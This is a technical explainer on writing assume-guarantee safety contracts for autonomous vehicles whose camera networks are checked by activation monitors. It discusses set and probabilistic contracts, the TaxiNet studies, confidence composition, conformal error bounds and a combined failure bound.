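The labels can be more accurate than any information available on board at the time. People can examine the image without hurry, and later frames often show what an unclear shape was. Test vehicles could carry a separate reference sensor to measure the gap to the car ahead. Engineers can also collect evidence by running a new network in shadow mode, where it processes real images but does not control the vehicle, so its errors do no harm.

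Engineers can estimate a silent error rate from single frames, but a claim about hours of driving requires a random sample of complete drives, with labels dense enough to reveal short errors. They should also record the conditions of each sample, such as light, weather and place, to see whether the mix of conditions has changed and where the error rate is highest.

Engineers should also label a random sample of flagged inputs. With this sample, the silent sample and the alarm rate, they can estimate current recall and alarm precision. After a software update, the old rates no longer apply, because the new network makes different errors and its monitor is silent on different images. But the correct answers for the stored images stay the same. If the sample includes both flagged and silent images, engineers can run the new network and its monitor on all of them, weight the results to correct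 for how likely each image was to be saved, and get a first estimate of the new silent error rate before the update is used on the road.

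## How should an assume-guarantee argument word a monitor-backed assumption?

If the monitor misses even one perception error, the simplest wording of the assumption, "perception is correct whenever the monitor is silent", is false. In the reconstructed digit test, the monitor missed 37 errors in 10,000 images even at its strictest setting. The planner's proof may still be valid, but it would rest on a premise the engineers know to be false.

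Engineers can repair the sentence by weakening it in one of two ways. They can replace "correct" with a property that they can prove for every accepted activation, which gives a *set contract*, or replace "whenever" with a probability, which gives a *probabilistic contract*.

Leaving the assumption out doesn't solve the problem, although it seems to be common. For *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems. Safety was the most frequent guarantee, but only 8.5% of the labels they gave the assumptions concerned sensing or perception, while 53.8% concerned how the papers modelled the system. Some perception assumptions may be hidden inside those models. But a guarantee proved for a model applies to a real vehicle only if the assumptions connecting the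 two hold, and those assumptions have to be written down before anyone can monitor them.

### The set contract

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that reads a camera image and computes the next waypoint for the car. They used the procedure from the first section, in which a verification tool proves that no activations inside a recorded region lead to a forbidden output. The resulting contract has two parts:

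- Assumption: the activations at the monitored layer lie in the recorded region.
- Guarantee: the output is not in the forbidden set.

The monitor makes the proof easier. Without it, the proof would have to cover a region containing the activations of every possible image, including images that no camera on a road would record, such as pictures without texture. The verification tool would keep returning these as counterexamples.

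Suppose the monitored layer has two neurons. In the training data, the first activation, z₁, was always between 0 and 2, and the second, z₂, was always between 1 and 3. The rest of the network computes z₁ − z₂, the sideways position of the waypoint in metres, where positive numbers mean left. Within those ranges, the smallest possible output is 0 − 3 = −3 and the largest is 2 − 1 = 1. If the monitor is silent, the waypoint is therefore at most three metres to the right and one metre to the left, which proves that it meets a requirement to be no more than 1.5 metres to the left.

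The proof doesn't establish that the waypoint fits the road, because the road doesn't appear in the calculation. With the activations (2, 1), the network sends the car one metre to the left. If the road bends right, this is a mistake, but the monitor is silent and the output satisfies the contract.

A tighter region can give a stronger guarantee. Cheng and colleagues found that the smallest and largest value of each neuron were often not enough for a useful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. These extra limits cut the box down to a smaller polyhedron. If z₂ − z₁ was always between 0 and 2 in the training data, the monitor can also check that it stays in that range. The output must then lie between −2 and 0 while the monitor is silent, which proves that the car never steers left during that time. However, the monitor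 also raises an alarm on some inputs that the box would have accepted.

### Bringing the scene into the proof

A more useful guarantee would be that the network never steers far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on millions of pixels, so Cheng and colleagues train a second, small network, called an input property characterizer. It takes the activations at the monitored layer as input and is trained to output yes if the image shows such a bend. The verification tool then searches the region for activations that produce a yes and also lead to a forbidden output. If there are none, the guarantee holds for every image on which the monitor is silent and the characterizer outputs yes.

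To turn this into a guarantee about roads, the engineers have to assume that the characterizer is right on every image, including those it has never seen. For a characterizer that makes mistakes, the paper offers a statistical version. Let *g* be the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − *g*, because a forbidden output on a silent image of a right-hand bend is possible only if the characterizer missed the bend:

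P(right-hand bend, silent and forbidden output) ≤ *g*

This probability can be high even when the characterizer misses many bends. If 2% of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses a quarter of them, *g* is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%. But the proof gives no protection on a quarter of right-hand bends, so a safety case should also state the share of bends that the characterizer misses. Engineers can estimate that share only from labelled images, so a set contract about the scene is partly a statistical claim.

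In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight in that case, and they suspect that the network itself is the reason. For other properties, such as whether there is traffic in the next lane, the characterizer did little better than chance. A network that computes waypoints doesn't need to keep such information in its last layers, so the method works best for properties that the network uses.

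In the motorway example, a set contract can't guarantee that the gap reported to the planner is accurate, because two scenes with different gaps can produce the same activations. The contract could still rule out absurd outputs, such as a negative gap.

### The probabilistic contract

Let ŷ be the reported value, *y* the true value, δ (delta) the largest error that the planner can tolerate, and *C* the stated operating conditions. The probabilistic contract is

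P(|ŷ − y| > δ given silence and *C*) ≤ ε

The bound ε (epsilon) on the silent error rate comes from labelled silent images, as described earlier. The formula alone is still incomplete, because the same network and monitor can have many different values of ε. The contract should fix the following:

- The tolerance δ has to be at most the margin in the planning contract. If the planner allows for two metres, a bound on errors above three metres is of no use to it.
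- The conditions *C* have to be ones that some component can check, such as daylight or the type of road.
- The population is the driving from which the engineers drew their sample, for example one fleet in one country.
- The sampling unit is whatever they counted, such as a frame or a drive. A bound per frame doesn't give a bound per hour.
- The confidence level is the one that the engineers used to calculate ε, for example 95%.

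Measurements of TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft, show why the conditions matter. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from a camera image. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate counts for bright and dark scenes. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network was correct for 964 bright images and gave one particular wrong heading for 44. In the dark, it was correct for 499 images and gave the same wrong heading for 621. If a contract left out the lighting, its ε would depend mostly on the mix of bright and dark images.

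A probabilistic contract can hold even when the monitor raises no alarm on a particular wrong prediction. The planner therefore can't assume the reported gap is correct, and the engineers need a way to derive a claim about the whole vehicle from a probability of perception errors.

### Confusion matrices with a guard

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same aircraft system, made this step with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network reports each state for each true state. The study divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three. Of 7,035 images with a straight heading, for example, the network reported 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right, which gives probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%. These probabilities replaced the camera and network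 in a model of the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculated how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn too far.

They also added a runtime guard, which is a kind of activation monitor. It contains rules about neuron values in the last layers that are associated with errors of more than one metre or five degrees, and it raises an alarm when an image matches a rule. The guard was silent on 9,125 of the 11,108 images. The table gives the share of correct answers, calculated from the published counts where the study doesn't print it:

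| True state | All images | Silent images |
|---|---|---|
| Heading, all | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Heading left | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Heading straight | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Heading right | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Position, all | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| On the centreline | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Right of the centreline | 65.8% | 62.8% |

Overall, the heading estimate was more likely to be correct when the guard was silent, but the guard raised an alarm on only 34% of the images with a wrong heading. With the aircraft somewhat to the right of the centreline, the position estimate was *less* likely to be correct when the guard was silent. In this state the guard rejected 407 images, and the network had placed the aircraft correctly on 353 of them. A contract with a single ε for all positions would hide this, but the confusion matrix shows it because it has separate probabilities for each true state.

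In the model, the guarded aircraft was less likely to leave the taxiway. It takes another picture after an alarm and aborts after ten alarms in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that aborting was very unlikely, but this result depends heavily on their stated assumption that images are independent and come from a fixed distribution. Under that assumption, the model gives every new picture the same 17.9% chance of an alarm, so the probability of ten alarms in a row is about one in 30 million. Consecutive pictures on a real taxiway aren't independent.

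Rare confusions are another weak point. The network never reported a position on the left for the 629 images taken from the far right of the taxiway, but by the rule of three, this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the aircraft's risk, but these intervals leave out every confusion that hadn't occurred in the data. The calculation with intervals was also slow, reaching only four steps within a two-hour limit, whereas the calculation without them handled 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

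### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A closed-loop proof usually depends on several assumptions, of which accurate perception is only one. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a way to combine them:

1. The engineers prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, for example A₁ and A₂ together.
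2. They build a monitor for each assumption. Instead of an alarm or silence, each monitor outputs a confidence, an estimate of the probability that its assumption holds.
3. They combine the outputs. If safety needs both assumptions, the simplest combination is the product of the two confidences.

Engineers can use a binary activation monitor in the second step if they replace its silence with 1 − ε from the probabilistic contract. If 1 − ε is 95% and a brake monitor also reports 95%, the product is about 90%.

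The product is exact if the assumptions are independent and both confidences are accurate. If the engineers can't argue for independence, they can use the sum of the two confidences minus 1, which is a lower limit however the assumptions depend on each other. In this example it also gives 90%. With two confidences of 70%, the product is 49% and the lower limit is 40%, so independence matters more when the confidences are lower.

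The worst mistake in a safety case is stating too high a confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues define the *conservative calibration error* as the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeds the actual probability. They prove that if the combined confidence overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most *e*, it also overstates the probability of safety by at most *e*. This follows because the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as likely as the assumptions.

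The product of the monitors' confidences can be too high even if each monitor is fairly accurate. If each monitor is off by at most 5 percentage points, then under the paper's independence conditions, a combined confidence of 90% guarantees only a 72% probability (0.85 × 0.85) that both assumptions hold.

They tested the method on two simulated systems, a weak car that has to gain speed before it can climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Neither system used a camera network. For the car, the probability that a random safe moment received a higher confidence than a random unsafe one was 0.78 with the product, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 with the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the probability was 0.82 with the product and 0.80 and 0.66 with the separate monitors.

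However, in the worst of ten confidence bands, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. When the researchers tuned the monitors to be more cautious, the overstatement disappeared for the underwater vehicle but barely changed for the car, where one monitor became more overconfident in its highest band. They suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning and not as the final judgment on safety. That seems right, because a planner relies most on the highest band.

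### Which output sequences are safe?

Another approach is to start with the vehicle and work out how wrong perception can be before it causes harm. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) model TaxiNet's controller and aircraft without the network and allow any output in its place. An algorithm works backwards from the failures to find every sequence of outputs that could lead to one. The *weakest assumption* allows all other sequences, so it forbids nothing that the controller and aircraft could safely tolerate.

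In the simplest version, the position and heading each have three bands. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. If the network's output makes the controller turn right, the aircraft moves into the right-hand band, pointing right. The next output must make the controller turn left, since going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway and another right turn would rotate it too far. A monitor can check this rule from the outputs alone and abort if they violate it.

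An output can be safe without being correct. If the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right, three outputs are safe because they all make the controller turn left: the correct one, one that gets only the position wrong and one that gets only the heading wrong. Engineers could therefore improve the probabilistic contract by counting only outputs that are unsafe for the true state as errors. ε would then measure the errors that affect the vehicle's safety, not every deviation above δ.

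The monitor for this version has seven states. With 303 possible outputs, the monitor has 301 states, and the algorithm took about 82 seconds to build it. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed with a model checker that the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

This guarantee has no ε, but it depends on a very simple model of the aircraft. The starting state is known and every command has exactly one result, so the monitor can track the aircraft from the commands alone. The seven monitor states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. A gust of wind could move a real aircraft into another band without changing the monitor's state, and the monitor might then accept a dangerous output.

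The guarantee also reduces availability. For both versions of the network tested, the probability that the monitor aborts approached 100% as taxiing continued, though more slowly for the more accurate version. An activation monitor wouldn't solve this problem, but it could add protection where the aircraft model is wrong, because it responds to the image as well as the commands.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

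The assumption can also be a limit on the size of the perception error. Many verification tools can calculate a reachable set, meaning all the states a vehicle could be in after a given number of steps if every perception error stays within the limit. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe as long as the limit holds. A single limit has to cover the largest error anywhere, which can make the reachable sets too large to be useful.

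Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, set a separate limit for each region of the state space:

1. They divide the possible states into *M* regions.
2. For each calibration run and each region, they record the largest perception error while the vehicle was there.
3. Conformal calibration turns these numbers into a limit for each region, which a new run exceeds with a probability of at most α/*M*.
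4. Adding up these probabilities, the chance that a new run exceeds any limit at any time is at most α.
5. The verification tool calculates the reachable sets with these limits, and they contain the whole run with a probability of at least 1 − α.

The sampling unit is again a whole run. The tool accounts for every region the vehicle might be in, so the vehicle doesn't need to identify its true region while driving.

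The test used another simulated car on a hill, with a network that estimated the car's position from blurred images. The car started near −0.5 and had to reach 0.45, and α was 5%:

| Error limit | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One limit everywhere | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| A limit for each moment (earlier method) | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
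| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With one limit everywhere, the largest set is almost as long as the whole route, so it hardly narrows down where the car is. Using seven regions reduces the uncertainty to about half that of the earlier method, but the calculation takes five times as long. The car's controller received the true velocity, so the result covers errors in only one of its two inputs.

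A 5% chance per run is far too high for a vehicle, and lowering it takes many more calibration runs. With seven regions, α = 5% requires at least 139 calibration runs, and α = 0.01% requires at least 69,999. As with the other conformal guarantees, the probability is an average over calibration sets.

Engineers could add an activation monitor to Waite and colleagues' method, which doesn't use one, by recording the largest error in each region among only the frames without an alarm. The limits would then apply when there is no alarm, and the fallback would handle the frames with one. The calibration runs would have to include the monitor and its fallback, because the method requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and braking after an alarm changes where the car goes next.

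### One bound for both verdicts

A complete argument needs a contract for alarms as well as for silence. The planning contract can keep its original form. Suppose that planning and control meet their contracts. While the monitor is silent, the vehicle can then fail only if the perception output is wrong. After an alarm, it fails only if the fallback fails. Every failure belongs to one of these two cases, so

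P(failure) ≤ P(error and silent) + P(alarm) × P(fallback fails given an alarm)

The sign is ≤ because many silent errors do no harm.

The digit monitor again provides numbers, although nobody brakes for a misread digit. Suppose the fallback fails after 1% of alarms:

| γ | Silent errors | Alarms | Alarms × 1% | Bound on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1.19% | 0% | 0% | 1.19% |
| 0 | 0.37% | 7.66% | 0.08% | 0.45% |
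| 1 | 0.75% | 2.01% | 0.02% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 1.00% | 0.60% | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The strictest setting has the lowest bound, even though about nine in ten of its alarms are for correct predictions. γ = 2 looked like the best of the three settings when judged by alarm precision.

The order depends on the fallback. If it fails after 10% of alarms, the bound is 1.14% at γ = 0, 0.95% at γ = 1 and 1.06% at γ = 2, so γ = 1 is now best. In general, adding a monitor lowers the bound only if

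P(fallback fails given an alarm) < alarm precision

because each alarm replaces the risk of a wrong prediction with the risk of a failed fallback. At γ = 0, the alarm precision is 10.7%, so a fallback that fails more often than this makes the bound worse than having no monitor. Engineers should therefore choose γ together with the fallback, and the bound gives them a way to do it. It doesn't include the cost of lost availability, which is highest at γ = 0.

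The argument has to use the fallback's failure rate in situations where the monitor raised an alarm. Heavy rain, for example, may both cause the alarm and weaken the radar that the fallback relies on. A fallback that fails in 1% of all tests might then fail far more often after an alarm.

If the silent error rate applies only under conditions *C*, the bound needs another term, P(silent and not *C*), for silence outside those conditions. Kläs and colleagues took this cautious approach when they counted every out-of-scope case as a failure. All the terms must also refer to the same unit, so engineers can't add silent errors per frame to fallback failures per drive.

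### Model wording

Three contracts could replace the faulty sentence in the motorway example. The numbers are invented. The set contract might read:

> Whenever the activations at layer 12 of network version 4 lie in region R, the reported gap is between 0 and 250 metres. The monitor checks on every image whether the activations lie in R and raises an alarm if they do not. The proof allows for rounding errors in the vehicle's computer. This contract does not assure that the reported gap matches the true gap.

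The probabilistic contract covers accuracy:

> This contract applies to the fleet's daytime motorway driving in Germany without snow or fog. For a frame drawn at random from this driving, given that the monitor is silent, the probability that the reported gap differs from the true gap by more than two metres is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The evidence is a random sample of 3,000 silent frames, each from a different drive, with no such error among them. The bound is per frame, not per drive, and applies only to network version 4 with monitor version 2.

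A third contract covers alarms:

> When the monitor raises an alarm, the planner stops using the camera's gap estimate within 0.2 seconds and uses the radar to keep a longer following distance. For a flagged frame drawn at random from the same driving, the probability that the car fails to keep a safe gap over the next ten seconds is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The evidence is a random sample of 300 flagged frames, each from a different drive, with no such failures.

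If the monitor flags at most 5% of frames, the last two contracts together bound the probability of failure at 0.1% + 5% × 1% = 0.15% per frame, within the stated conditions and with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Silent errors account for 0.1 percentage points of this total, so improving the fallback alone cannot bring the bound below 0.1%.
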